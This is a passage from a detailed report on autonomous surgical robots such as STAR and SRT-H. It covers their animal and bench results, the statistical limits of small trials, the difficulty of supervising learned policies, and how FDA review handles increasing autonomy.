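The researchers stopped the pressure test at 1.2 psi to preserve the tissue for microscopy. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's held up to that limit, but STAR's other two failed at a fifth of that pressure or less. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins, which is too generous given those two failures. But the study had only one surgeon's join for comparison, so it cannot show how often a surgeon's join would fail at such low pressures. Healing and inflammation looked similar in all five animals.

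STAR placed 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in the pigs, compared with the surgeon's 57%. The surgeon placed only 21 stitches, so chance could easily explain the difference. STAR's large lead over hand-held instruments on artificial bowel therefore nearly disappeared in living animals. Swollen tissue, gas leaking from the abdomen and bending of the tool made the robot's work harder.

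Some accounts confuse the results from artificial bowel with those from pigs. OR Manager (2025), summarising an article by the team, says that STAR placed nearly six stitches before it needed a correction. That matches the results in artificial bowel (118 stitches and 20 corrections), but in pigs the figure was about three. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review, says that STAR's stitches in pigs had more consistent spacing and bite size than surgeons' stitches, but the team reported those measurements only for artificial bowel. According to Robotics 24/7's *Johns Hopkins STAR Performs First Robotic Laparascopic Surgery Without Human Guidance*, Axel Krieger, the senior researcher, said that STAR had produced significantly better results in four animals than humans did. The comparison with one control pig does not support that claim.

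### What people did during the autonomous runs

The headline's "without human guidance" is wrong as well. In the pig operations, people did all of the following:

- opened the abdomen, cut the bowel and hung the two ends in position with threads through the abdominal wall
- attached the markers
- adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch
- approved the stitching plans
- approved each firing of the needle
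- cleared loose thread before the robot tightened each stitch
- watched for missed stitches and repositioned the tool for 29 of the 86
- closed the abdomen

The whole procedure took about four hours, including roughly one hour of stitching by STAR. The 66% success rate is the share of stitches for which the operator did not have to move the tool, though the robot was still supervised as it placed them.

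The team had added some of these approvals to protect the animals, so the pig operations were less autonomous than the tests on artificial bowel. This difference affects which level of autonomy STAR should be given. In a preprint of the study, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021) claimed level 3, but in the published version they wrote only of "enhanced" autonomy. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, still place STAR at level 3. That level fits the tests on artificial bowel, where the operator chose between two plans and the robot did most of the work. In the pigs, the operator had fewer plans to choose from and authorised every stitch, which is closer to level 2.

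Planning and close supervision also took nearly 19 minutes per pig, about half of the extra time STAR needed compared with the surgeon. Most of the rest came from the low speed limits the team set for safety. Fewer approvals would make STAR faster, but the operator could then catch a bad stitch only after the needle had gone through.

### Would more even stitches mean fewer leaks?

Even stitching plausibly reduces leaks, since a single wide gap can let fluid through. The higher leak pressures in 2016 are the best evidence for this. But the bowel's blood supply, contamination, and the surgeon's decisions also affect whether a join heals, so a join might still fail in bowel with too little blood even if a robot spaced the stitches perfectly.

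Sewing evenly may also be weaker evidence of competence in a robot than in a surgeon. A surgeon who sews evenly has usually practised for years and is probably better at judging whether tissue is healthy enough to join. STAR can sew evenly without that judgement. Nagy and Haidegger similarly point out that nobody has shown that the measures used to assess surgeons also reflect the quality of automated surgery.

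The pigs were also easier to operate on than many people who need this surgery. The researchers cut healthy bowel and placed it where the robot could reach. STAR depends on that positioning and on the markers, which are difficult to get approved for long-term use in the body. The team has trained a neural network to find the corners of the bowel without markers, and its average error was well within the limit. However, the test used 25 frames from the same 45-second video of artificial bowel as the training frames, so it is weak evidence of how the network would perform on bloody tissue in a patient. The same group has since turned to a robot that learns from recorded demonstrations.

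Even if none of the four joins leaked during the week, the true leak rate could be as high as one in two. If surgeons' joins leaked 10% of the time, a trial would need more than 400 patients in each group to reliably show that STAR had halved the rate. The comparison should also include staplers, because they can join bowel in seconds, as the robotics researcher Blake Hannaford told Strickland. He thought the task did not justify equipment as elaborate as STAR. The STAR team replied that it had chosen the task as a proof of concept. That is reasonable for research, but a hospital would need evidence that STAR's joins leak less often than stapled ones.

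## Robots that learn to operate from demonstrations

STAR's engineers wrote rules for where to place a stitch and when to plan again. Several research groups, including the Johns Hopkins group that worked on STAR, now use imitation learning instead. They record people operating a surgical instrument and train the robot's control software to reproduce the movements. Engineers no longer have to foresee every situation, but they have no written rule to consult when the robot does something odd.

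### How a robot learns from recordings

Engineers call the trained software a policy. It takes in camera images and outputs the next movements. Each recording pairs the images at one moment, *oₜ*, with the movement the person made then, *aₜ*. In the simplest form of imitation learning, training adjusts the policy *f* to make the total squared difference between its movements and the person's as small as possible:

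Σ |*f*(*oₜ*) − *aₜ*|²

Surgical policies usually output a second or two of movement at a time, relative to the instrument's current position, and then use new images to plan the next movement.

A well-known weakness of this method is that skilled demonstrators seldom miss, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do after a miss. A policy that drifts a few millimetres off course receives images unlike those in its training data, makes larger errors and drifts further. Researchers therefore record recoveries as well. For example, in *SurgeCount* (2026), a paper on a robot that counts surgical sponges, an operator takes over when the policy begins to fail and steers the robot back. The researchers add the correction to the training data and discard the failed movements.

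Long operations make the problem worse because each task depends on the ones before it. If a robot did each of 17 tasks correctly 97% of the time, and errors were independent, it would complete all 17 correctly in only about 60% of operations (0.97¹⁷ ≈ 0.60).

### SRT-H: instructions in words, then movements

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, the best-known surgical system that learns from demonstrations. It controls a research version of the da Vinci robot during part of a gallbladder removal. The cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery connect the gallbladder to the body. The robot has to place three clips on each tube and cut the tube between the clips.

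The system has two policies, and they work together as follows, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from DeepLearning.AI:

1. Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope. It outputs an instruction in words for the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
2. It also outputs a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag that indicates whether the robot needs to correct itself.
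3. If the flag is off, the low-level policy receives the task instruction. If the flag is on, it receives the corrective instruction instead.
4. The low-level policy combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from two cameras mounted on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

The high-level policy chose the right task instruction 97% of the time and set the correction flag properly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction out of 18 possible ones only 70% of the time. Unless a poor correction causes damage, its effect lasts only until the next instruction a few seconds later.

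### The training data

Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the recordings in *ImitateCholec*. They comprise more than 18,000 demonstrations, or about 20 hours, on 34 pig gallbladders. The work was ex vivo, meaning on tissue removed from the body. Before each session, the researchers separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue so that both were clearly visible. They then divided the clipping and cutting into 17 tasks:

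| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Grasp the neck of the gallbladder | 1 |
| Place a clip (three on each tube) | 6 |
| Cut a tube | 2 |
| Return to the starting position after each clip or cut | 8 |

Nearly half of the tasks are therefore return movements, which are probably much easier than the rest.

For the recovery demonstrations, the person at the console started with an instrument in the wrong place, as if the robot had just missed, and then completed the task. The team had to guess which mistakes the robot would make. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), Axel Krieger, who was also the senior researcher on STAR, said the hardest part of the work was guessing these mistakes and collecting the data.

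Krieger also said in that interview that the robot learned by watching expert surgeons. But according to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants with no clinical role made the recordings after a surgical resident had trained them. Such recordings may be good enough for teaching the robot to place clips, but the robot did not learn from surgeons how to judge difficult anatomy.

The recordings also left out many of the conditions that make such judgement necessary. The researchers excluded about 10% of the gallbladders for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. To reuse the tissue, they mostly recorded with clips that did not lock and scissors that did not close fully. Only the last demonstration of each clipping or cutting task on a gallbladder used a working clip or an actual cut, so most of the data do not show how tissue behaves after it is cut.

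### Eight gallbladders

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it completed all 17 tasks on each. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. The team's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), has videos of three such corrections. In the first, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, and the high-level policy redirected it to only one. In the second, the applier overshot its target, and in the third, the grasper missed the gallbladder.

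The ZME Science headline is wrong on two points. The robot did only the middle part of the operation, after someone had exposed the tubes and before anyone detached the gallbladder from the liver. It also had help from people, who loaded clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors while it paused. ZME Science credits the robot with switching tools, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* attributes this to the human assistants, which fits the equipment that Hansen and colleagues describe.

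The robot still succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position and added a blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. The dye tested whether the robot could cope with a change of colour, but not whether it could deal with a bleeding vessel. Tissue on a bench also does not move with breathing.

In a small comparison with one expert surgeon, the robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance but took about 41% longer. Krieger explained that the team ran it slowly so that people could intervene. The researchers altered the instruments for this test so that they would not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue but meant the test could not compare how well their clips would hold.

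The team also tested the system without corrective instructions, without the cameras on the instruments, without some additional training of the high-level policy, and with a single policy in place of the two levels. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from its mistakes. There were about six corrections per procedure, so a robot that could not recover would probably have failed on most of the gallbladders.

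### What eight successes in eight can show

A perfect record in a small test is compatible with a high failure rate. If a robot fails in a proportion *p* of operations, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

SRT-H succeeded in all eight operations, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 31% (one-sided 95% confidence). Its true failure rate may be far lower, but eight successes are too few to rule out a rate that high.

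Counting all 136 tasks (8 × 17) does not improve the result. With no failures in 136 tasks, the failure rate per task could still be as high as 2.2%, which gives the same 31% chance of at least one failure over 17 tasks.

Showing that serious injuries are rare takes many more operations. Suppose a hospital wanted to know that the robot seriously injures fewer than 0.3% of patients. Solving the same formula for *n* gives about 1,000 operations without such an injury. If one injury occurred, the number would rise to nearly 1,600.

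Even 1,000 operations would support this conclusion only if they resembled the later ones. Leaving out patients with unusual anatomy would make the robot look safer than it is. Retraining the policy halfway through would also weaken the evidence, because the earlier operations would have tested different software.

### From a practice pad to real tissue

Policies can fail badly when the surroundings change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, tested this with a da Vinci research robot that had to pick up a surgical needle. They trained a policy on 500 demonstrations recorded on a practice pad for suturing. They then ran it 20 times on the pad, 20 times on pig liver and gallbladder, and 20 times on chicken breast with fake blood. The researchers also trained versions on other data:

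| Training data | Practice pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pad demonstrations | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1,000 pad demonstrations | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 500 pad demonstrations and 500 surgical video clips | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| The same, with the movements in the clips set to zero | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

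With the same needle and task, success fell from 85% on the pad to 5% on pig tissue. Doubling the number of pad demonstrations did not help, but adding clips from real surgery raised success on pig tissue to 50%.

Surgical videos are plentiful but lack data on how the instruments moved. Chen and colleagues estimated the movements by adjusting a computer model of the instrument until its image matched each video frame. The estimated positions were off by an average of 6.3 millimetres for the needle holder and 9.5 for scissors. Such rough estimates are probably still useful because the policy learns from changes between frames, so a constant error largely cancels out. The last row of the table shows that the clips helped little without the estimated movements.

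The policy in the table, ACT, is fairly simple. Gr00t-H, a larger model that other researchers had already trained on surgical robot data, succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on pig tissue after training on the pad alone. A version of Gr00t-H that also used the video clips and received the needle's starting position had the best result on pig tissue, 14 of 20. The drop to 5% is therefore an extreme case, but every version did worse on real tissue than on the pad.

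Chen and colleagues also tested the cutting task from gallbladder surgery. ACT succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts on an artificial gallbladder but only 3 of 20 on real ones. Adding video raised the result on real gallbladders to 14 of 20. When the duct and artery of real gallbladders had swapped sides or were not fully exposed, it succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. Policies trained only on artificial organs often misjudged depth or approached the wrong tube. Cutting the wrong tube in a patient could be disastrous, and Hansen and colleagues had excluded unusual anatomy from their recordings.

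SRT-H probably did much better because it learned from real gallbladders prepared in a standard way. A success rate applies only to the conditions of the test, so a hospital with different cameras, lighting or patients would need to check it again. Chen and colleagues note that they tested only one robot system.

### An appendectomy policy in live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy in living animals. Their team, based mainly at Seoul National University, recorded demonstrations without a robot by attaching a small sensor unit to ordinary keyhole instruments. The unit measured the instrument's angle, how far it had entered the body and how wide its jaws were open. A surgeon removed the appendixes of four live rabbits and rehearsed the steps many times on each, which yielded 849 usable demonstrations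 totalling 135 minutes.

The team chose the policy's design by running 31 versions in a simulator, 16 times each. The usual test of such software, which measures how closely its movements match recordings it did not train on, would have favored one of the least safe versions. As the researchers allowed more of the image-processing network to adapt during training, this match steadily improved, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

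The policy then operated on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and an instrument that cuts with electric current. Each handover went as follows:

1. The surgeon placed the instruments inside the rabbit.
2. The surgeon compared six measurements of their position with the range in the demonstrations.
3. The surgeon gave control to the policy but could take it back at any moment.
4. While the policy moved the arms, the surgeon pressed a key to indicate the current phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cutting site or cutting.

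The policy completed the operation in three rabbits without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the left arm's joints were in an awkward configuration at the handover. Separate software that enforces joint limits stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up with no visible abnormality.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 |
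|---|---|---|---|
| Time under the policy's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s |
| Time with the cutting current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Starting measurements within the demonstrated range | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

This is an advance on bench tests, since the tissue was alive and the policy itself switched on the current. But the policy was in control for only 66 seconds in total. By the formula above, three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate of 63%, even without counting the fourth rabbit. The run on that rabbit failed at the handover, the stage that Nagy and Haidegger found researchers rarely test. In two of the successful runs, the team proceeded even though two of the six measurements were outside the demonstrated range, so it is unclear how much protection that check gave.

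The surgeon also kept the most important decision, when to start cutting. The team had trained software to recognise the phase from the video, but during the rabbit operations its estimate matched the surgeon's on only 24.6% of the policy's steps. In earlier tests on a rabbit cadaver, its estimate had typically jumped to the final phase, cutting, within about 11 seconds. In the simulator, using the software's estimate instead of the correct phase reduced successful lifts from 81% to 31%.

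Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue, but their evidence for this is weaker than for their other conclusions. They found that starting with a policy trained on cadavers gave no lasting benefit once they had enough recordings from live rabbits. However, they measured this on recordings, the method they had just shown to be misleading, and did not run a policy trained only on cadavers in a live animal.

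### Removing kidney tumours cut by cut

Another Johns Hopkins team avoided this kind of policy for cancer surgery. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* explains that systems such as SRT-H rely on detecting errors and then correcting them. A badly placed clip is visible, but a cut into a tumour may go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. By then the cut may have left cancer cells behind or spread them.

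The team used machine learning only to locate the tumour. A depth camera captured the kidney's visible surface, and a neural network estimated the position of the tumour and surrounding tissue underneath. The researchers trained the network on simulated cuts in a model of each patient's kidney that included how the kidney changes shape as the robot lifts the tumour. Conventional planning software then calculated the next cut. A supervisor reviewed each plan, and if they rejected it, the robot took a new image and planned again. The robot repeated this cycle for every slice, each about 3 millimetres wide.

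The robot removed eight tumours in a row from artificial kidneys, making 77 cuts, none of which entered a tumour. It aimed to leave 6 millimetres of healthy tissue around each tumour and was off by 1.6 millimetres on average.

According to figures the paper cites, surgeons leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue in about 5.5% of these operations on human patients. At that rate, surgeons would also get eight clean results in a row about 64% of the time, so the test does not show that the robot is better. The artificial kidneys did not bleed, and the team simulated open surgery with the surrounding organs out of the way. Still, the work shows that a robot can adapt to changing soft tissue and give a supervisor a plan to approve before each cut.

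### Other tests in living animals

Shanghai MicroPort MedBot said that its Toumai robot, using an AI model called Neuron, had operated on the bile duct of a 30-kilogram pig without human help on December 24, 2025. News outlets reported the operation in early 2026. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* attributes the account to a company statement, and Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* relies on a report in the South China Morning Post.

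No published paper appears to describe the operation, so this is a company's claim about one animal. The claim is also more modest than the headlines. According to tech360.tv, the robot did 88% of the surgical steps on its own, and people did the rest. That figure is hard to interpret unless the company explains how it counted steps and which ones needed help, because the remaining 12% could have been tool changes or the most dangerous moments of the operation.

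The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reported in a release that a learned system held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. Yee and colleagues describe these as assistive tasks. They note that the system learned by trial and error in simulation and did not use electric current.

Learned systems may control the camera during operations on patients before they do any cutting. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports that a robot controlled the camera throughout soft-tissue operations in living bodies. It gave a better view than a human assistant and reduced surgeons' reported workload. Krieger told Science Friday in July 2025 that the FDA had recently approved a camera system that follows the surgery by itself. He planned to test SRT-H on live pigs and then, with regulatory approval, in a first human study. He expected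 it to take a while before hospitals could use robots for procedures such as gallbladder removal.

### Why learned policies are hard to supervise

Krieger says that surgeons will always supervise these robots and take over if necessary. But as with the knee-cutting model ArthroCut, surgeons cannot review the movements beforehand, and SRT-H does not even have planned cuts for them to approve. Its instructions in words help somewhat, because a surgeon who reads that the robot is about to clip the left tube can object if it is the wrong tube. However, the instructions do not specify where on the tube the clip will go or how close the instrument will pass to the artery.

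This also makes the robot hard to place on the scale of autonomy. Level 3 requires a surgeon to approve a plan for the patient, and no surgeon does so here. Yet the robot handles only part of an operation and could not finish alone if something unexpected happened.

The surgeon also has little time to react. In the rabbit study, the controller limited the instruments to 50 millimetres per second. At that speed, an instrument would travel another 50 millimetres during a total delay of one second, which is a large distance in such a small animal. The cutting current was on for only three to five seconds per animal. Running the robot more slowly gives the surgeon more time, as it did with SRT-H, but lengthens the operation.

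A third difficulty is that a policy may give no warning when it encounters a situation it cannot handle. It outputs a movement for any image, including images unlike anything in its training data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the policies that headed for the wrong tube did not stop and request help. In the rabbit study, the phase-recognition software moved on to the cutting phase when it should have flagged the images as unfamiliar.

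Self-correction also complicates supervision. A surgeon who sees SRT-H's clip applier closing in on both tubes has to decide within seconds whether to stop the robot or wait for it to correct itself. The robot makes about six corrections per procedure, so waiting will usually be right. Over many operations the surgeon may learn to wait, as the Therac-25 operators learned to clear malfunction messages, and then wait too long when the robot doesn't correct itself.

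### Proposed remedies

The most convincing protection is a separate check that does not depend on the policy. Yee and colleagues required five conditions before the cutting current could come on:

- the policy's signal for the current exceeded a set threshold
- it had requested the current twice in a row
- the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed
- someone had armed the system
- the operator's own interlock allowed it

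The jaws were closed in all 108 samples recorded with the current on. This confirms that the interlock worked, but not that the policy made good decisions, because the current could not come on with the jaws open. Closed jaws also do not prove that the instrument is holding the right tissue. The joint-limit software provides better evidence of a working safeguard, since it stopped the fourth run before the policy had moved the arm. Like the hardware circuits on the Therac-20, both protections work even when the main software is wrong, though they are mostly software themselves.

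In the kidney experiments, an assistant could block all commands from the planning software to the robot arms and cut power to the cutting tool. A physical switch like this is better than a stop command that the policy has to carry out. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a policy that moves a camera in response to spoken-style instructions on artificial anatomy. The policy responded correctly to "stop" in all ten attempts but levelled the horizon in only five of ten. Ten successes in ten attempts are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%, which is far too high for an emergency stop.

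Having the surgeon approve each step, as in the kidney experiments, restores much of what the surgeon loses without an overall plan. This suits work that can pause between cuts, but it would be less useful if a vessel were bleeding. A surgeon asked to approve dozens of nearly identical plans may also stop reading them closely.

*SurgeCount* restricts the robot to a protocol that a person writes in advance, which sets the permitted skills, their order and what to do after a failure. An AI model selects only from those skills, and the system checks the images after each one. The same structure could work for clipping and cutting, with a surgeon reviewing the protocol before the operation. But counting sponges is much more forgiving than cutting tissue, so success at counting is only weak evidence that the structure would work in surgery.

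Other researchers want the robot to measure its own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues propose that the robot show its reasoning when its confidence is low or the surgeon asks, and move more cautiously when its information is poor. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes shared control, in which the surgeon takes over more of the movement as the robot's certainty falls. Both ideas work only if the robot is uncertain when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues report no test results, and they acknowledge that making a model fast enough for surgery may make its reasoning less reliable.

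Simulators could provide far more test runs than animals can. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses an AI model that predicts the result of each robot movement as video, so researchers can test a policy without a real robot. The researchers wrote strict criteria for success. For the first clip, for example, the applier has to surround the correct tube, close, leave the clip in place when it opens and return to its starting position. They count a run as a failure if a physically impossible event in the video affects the result.

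A thousand simulated operations would be useful for finding faults and comparing versions of a policy. They could not replace the thousand injury-free operations in the calculation above, because a simulator may be least accurate for the rare events that matter most, such as sudden bleeding. The simulator in the rabbit study overestimated at least one risk. It predicted that the chosen policy would strain an instrument against its entry point in 3 of 16 runs, but this did not happen in about 18 minutes of cadaver tests or in the live rabbits. Another simulator could just as easily underestimate a risk.

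These experiments mainly tested robots, but the safety case for using them also depends on the surgeon. Researchers could test supervising surgeons directly by inserting errors into a policy's movements on artificial tissue and counting how many the surgeons stop in time. Lyell and colleagues ran a similar test with prescribing software, planting errors that the software failed to flag. The surgical test would be cheap compared with an animal study, and it should include long stretches without robot errors, when a supervisor's attention is most likely to slip.

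## How regulators admit more autonomous surgical robots

A company that wanted to sell a robot like SRT-H in the United States would have to take it through one of three kinds of FDA review. The route depends on how risky the FDA considers the device and whether a similar device is already on the market, and none of the three has a threshold for autonomy.

### Three routes and the evidence they require

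| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | Clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low or moderate risk, with a similar device (the "predicate") already legally sold | The new device is substantially equivalent to the predicate | Only if the comparison requires it |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | The device is reasonably safe and effective, given suitable controls | Depends on the device |
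| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective on its own evidence | Yes |

FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the 510(k) standard as comparative and the premarket approval standard as independent. In a 510(k) application, a company may be able to rely on bench tests showing that its robot arm is as accurate as an older one. According to Penn State, a premarket approval application is more like one for a new drug, with laboratory studies, clinical investigations and manufacturing details. Only about 2% of devices that need review go through premarket approval or its variant for rare diseases, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014).

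The FDA treats surgical robots as moderate-risk devices, a precedent that Lee and colleagues trace to AESOP, the camera-holding arm of 1993. A De Novo decision can also set a precedent, because later robots may use the new device as their predicate. The first robot to stitch or clip soft tissue by itself could therefore set the standard of evidence for its competitors, which could gain clearance by matching it even if its trial were weak.

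Robots that surgeons control directly can also go through De Novo review. Reuters' *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026) reports that the company's Ottava robot, which a surgeon controls from a console, took this route in July.

Even when clinical data exist, they may cover only a short period. FDA cleared robots for removing the womb, prostate or part of the colon based on 30 days of follow-up, according to its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. That is long enough to detect most bleeding and leaks, but not a cancer that returns two years later. The agency has not authorised any robotically assisted device specifically for treating cancer, although surgeons may use one in cancer patients. If a robot chose its own cuts around a kidney tumour, 30 days of follow-up would be too short to show whether the cancer returned, which is the most important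 outcome.

### How the Senhance gained automatic functions

The Senhance, a keyhole surgery robot made by the US company Asensus Surgical, shows how a product can become more autonomous in small steps. The FDA first cleared it through the 510(k) route in 2017. The surgeon moved the instruments from a console and could steer the camera by looking at a different part of the screen, so the surgeon still controlled every movement.

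In 2020 the FDA cleared an image-processing unit that recognises the instruments and can move the camera to follow them. A 2021 clearance added three-dimensional measurements and digital labels that the surgeon can place on the image. Lee and colleagues put the current product at level 2, partly because of its automated camera control. They also quote marketing material describing software that identifies anatomy and safety hazards.

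None of these steps is alarming, since a surgeon can quickly correct a badly aimed camera. But a later robot might hold tissue aside, and the one after that might place a clip where the surgeon points. Each could be similar enough to its predecessor to seem like a modest update. By law, a device with different technology cannot get 510(k) clearance if it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. This rule protects patients only if reviewers recognise when a new function raises such questions.

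Successive clearances do not always add autonomy. Think Surgical, which makes the bone mill TSolution One, gained clearance in 2023 for TMINI, a handheld tool that follows a plan and compensates for the surgeon's hand movements. Lee and colleagues grade TMINI at level 2, below TSolution One.

### Do small changes add up without trials?

Critics call this accumulation of changes predicate creep. Each robot in a chain of clearances may differ only slightly from its predicate, yet the newest may do things that nobody tested in patients at any stage. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI-enabled devices satisfy the FDA by citing older devices without AI. According to Tuoi Tre News, he doubts the agency's traditional approach can ensure such devices are safe. Lee and colleagues ask whether a robot without machine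 learning should count as a predicate for one that has it.

The FDA replies that 510(k) review has become much more demanding. The average application has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. The agency has also barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates, most of them since 2012, and can move a whole type of device into the high-risk class. It says fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices have a serious or moderately serious recall in any year.

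A recall rate of 2% a year offers limited reassurance. If recalls were independent, about 18% of devices would be recalled over ten years. The rate is also an average that includes products as simple as examination gloves, so it is a poor guide to robots. And a recall depends on someone noticing a fault, which took surgeons years with ROBODOC. The FDA's power to bar predicates is more useful, but the agency normally uses it after problems have emerged.

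Requiring premarket approval for every new automatic function would also have drawbacks. The FDA argues that excessive review delays useful devices and takes its staff away from riskier ones. Lee and colleagues add that the time and cost of approval could keep newer and smaller companies out of the market, and that specialties with smaller device markets may fall further behind. These concerns are reasonable for a camera that follows an instrument, but much weaker for a robot that decides where to cut, because a company that cannot afford a trial of that function cannot know whether it is safe.

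A workable compromise would be to require new clinical evidence whenever a decision that could cause irreversible harm passes from the surgeon to the robot, whichever regulatory route the company uses. The FDA can already ask for clinical data in a 510(k) review, so not every robot would need premarket approval.

### Software changes approved in advance

Learned software creates a further problem because companies want to keep retraining it. Normally a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes before the company makes them. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software asks for:

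- a description of each planned change
- the data, tests and pass marks that the company will use to check it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. SAGES, a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, discussed the guidance in a 2025 white paper and argued that the existing device classes were designed for products with fixed functions.

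Such a plan could work well for narrow improvements. A company might retrain a clipping robot on more gallbladders and release the new version only if it did at least as well on separate recordings and tissue. The test material would need to be replaced regularly, because a company that keeps choosing the version with the best score will gradually tune its software to the test. A plan should not let the company remove the surgeon's approval of each clip, because the original safety case relied on that supervision.

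In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks whether software that takes several steps by itself, with fewer chances for human review, needs extra evaluation. In the paper, the FDA also suggests that developers of general-purpose models could give it confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. That could matter for robots like ArthroCut, whose maker adapts a model that someone else trained.

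### No US rule for levels of autonomy

No US rule sets requirements by level of autonomy. The FDA anticipated fully autonomous surgical robots in a 2015 discussion paper, but Medmarc's account suggests that the draft guidance of September 2026 is the agency's first formal guidance on any surgical robots. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document whose subjects include delays between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of movement, software, clinical data and training. The draft excludes autonomous robots, though Medmarc notes that the FDA considers some of the recommendations relevant to them.

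The FDA's terminology is inconsistent. Its public web page says that a robotically assisted device "is not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. In slides for a military health meeting, however, the FDA defines autonomous devices as those that perform some tasks or decisions with little or no human intervention, and lists robotic surgical systems with autonomous assistance as an example. A bone mill would fit the second description better than the first.

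The FDA scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for December 2 and 3, 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) says the aim is to learn from manufacturers, clinicians and patients how to weigh benefits and risks. The agenda includes basic terminology, according to Medmarc, so binding requirements probably won't come soon. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on both topics is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

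AdvaMed, a trade association for device manufacturers, wants the draft to be less prescriptive and more closely tied to risk, according to Targeted News Service. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups also raised questions about animal testing and simulation, which would be central to any application for a learned policy. ARPA-H, which is in the same government department as the FDA, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years to develop autonomous surgical robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

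### The loss of AI reviewers at the FDA

Case-by-case review depends heavily on the reviewers. Reuters reported in February 2026 that an FDA unit specialising in AI for medical imaging had lost about 15 of its 40 scientists since early 2025, through layoffs and departures. The unit's scientists had tried to make companies' models fail and checked whether performance declined over time. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its staff of around 30. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled.

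A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as other products and continues to recruit specialists. The department later told MedTech Dive that the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators. On March 25, the government's recruitment site listed only 13 FDA jobs. A former official said that training a reviewer takes two to three years. In October, device officials said they were focusing on restaffing, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

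The FDA's device centre reported that it authorised 124 new devices in 2025, about as many as in 2024, and expected to meet its deadlines. These figures don't show how thorough the reviews were, since an overworked reviewer can meet a deadline by asking fewer questions. Kelliann Payne, a lawyer who has dealt with the agency since the late 1990s, described to MedTech Dive delays and the most erratic timing of that period. Other lawyers and consultants said that their clients were getting less detailed or conflicting feedback, and one company learned that the FDA had changed its expectations for AI performance a year after an earlier meeting. These sources represent manufacturers or have left the agency, so their accounts do not show that an unsafe device was authorised.

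### Europe and the United Kingdom

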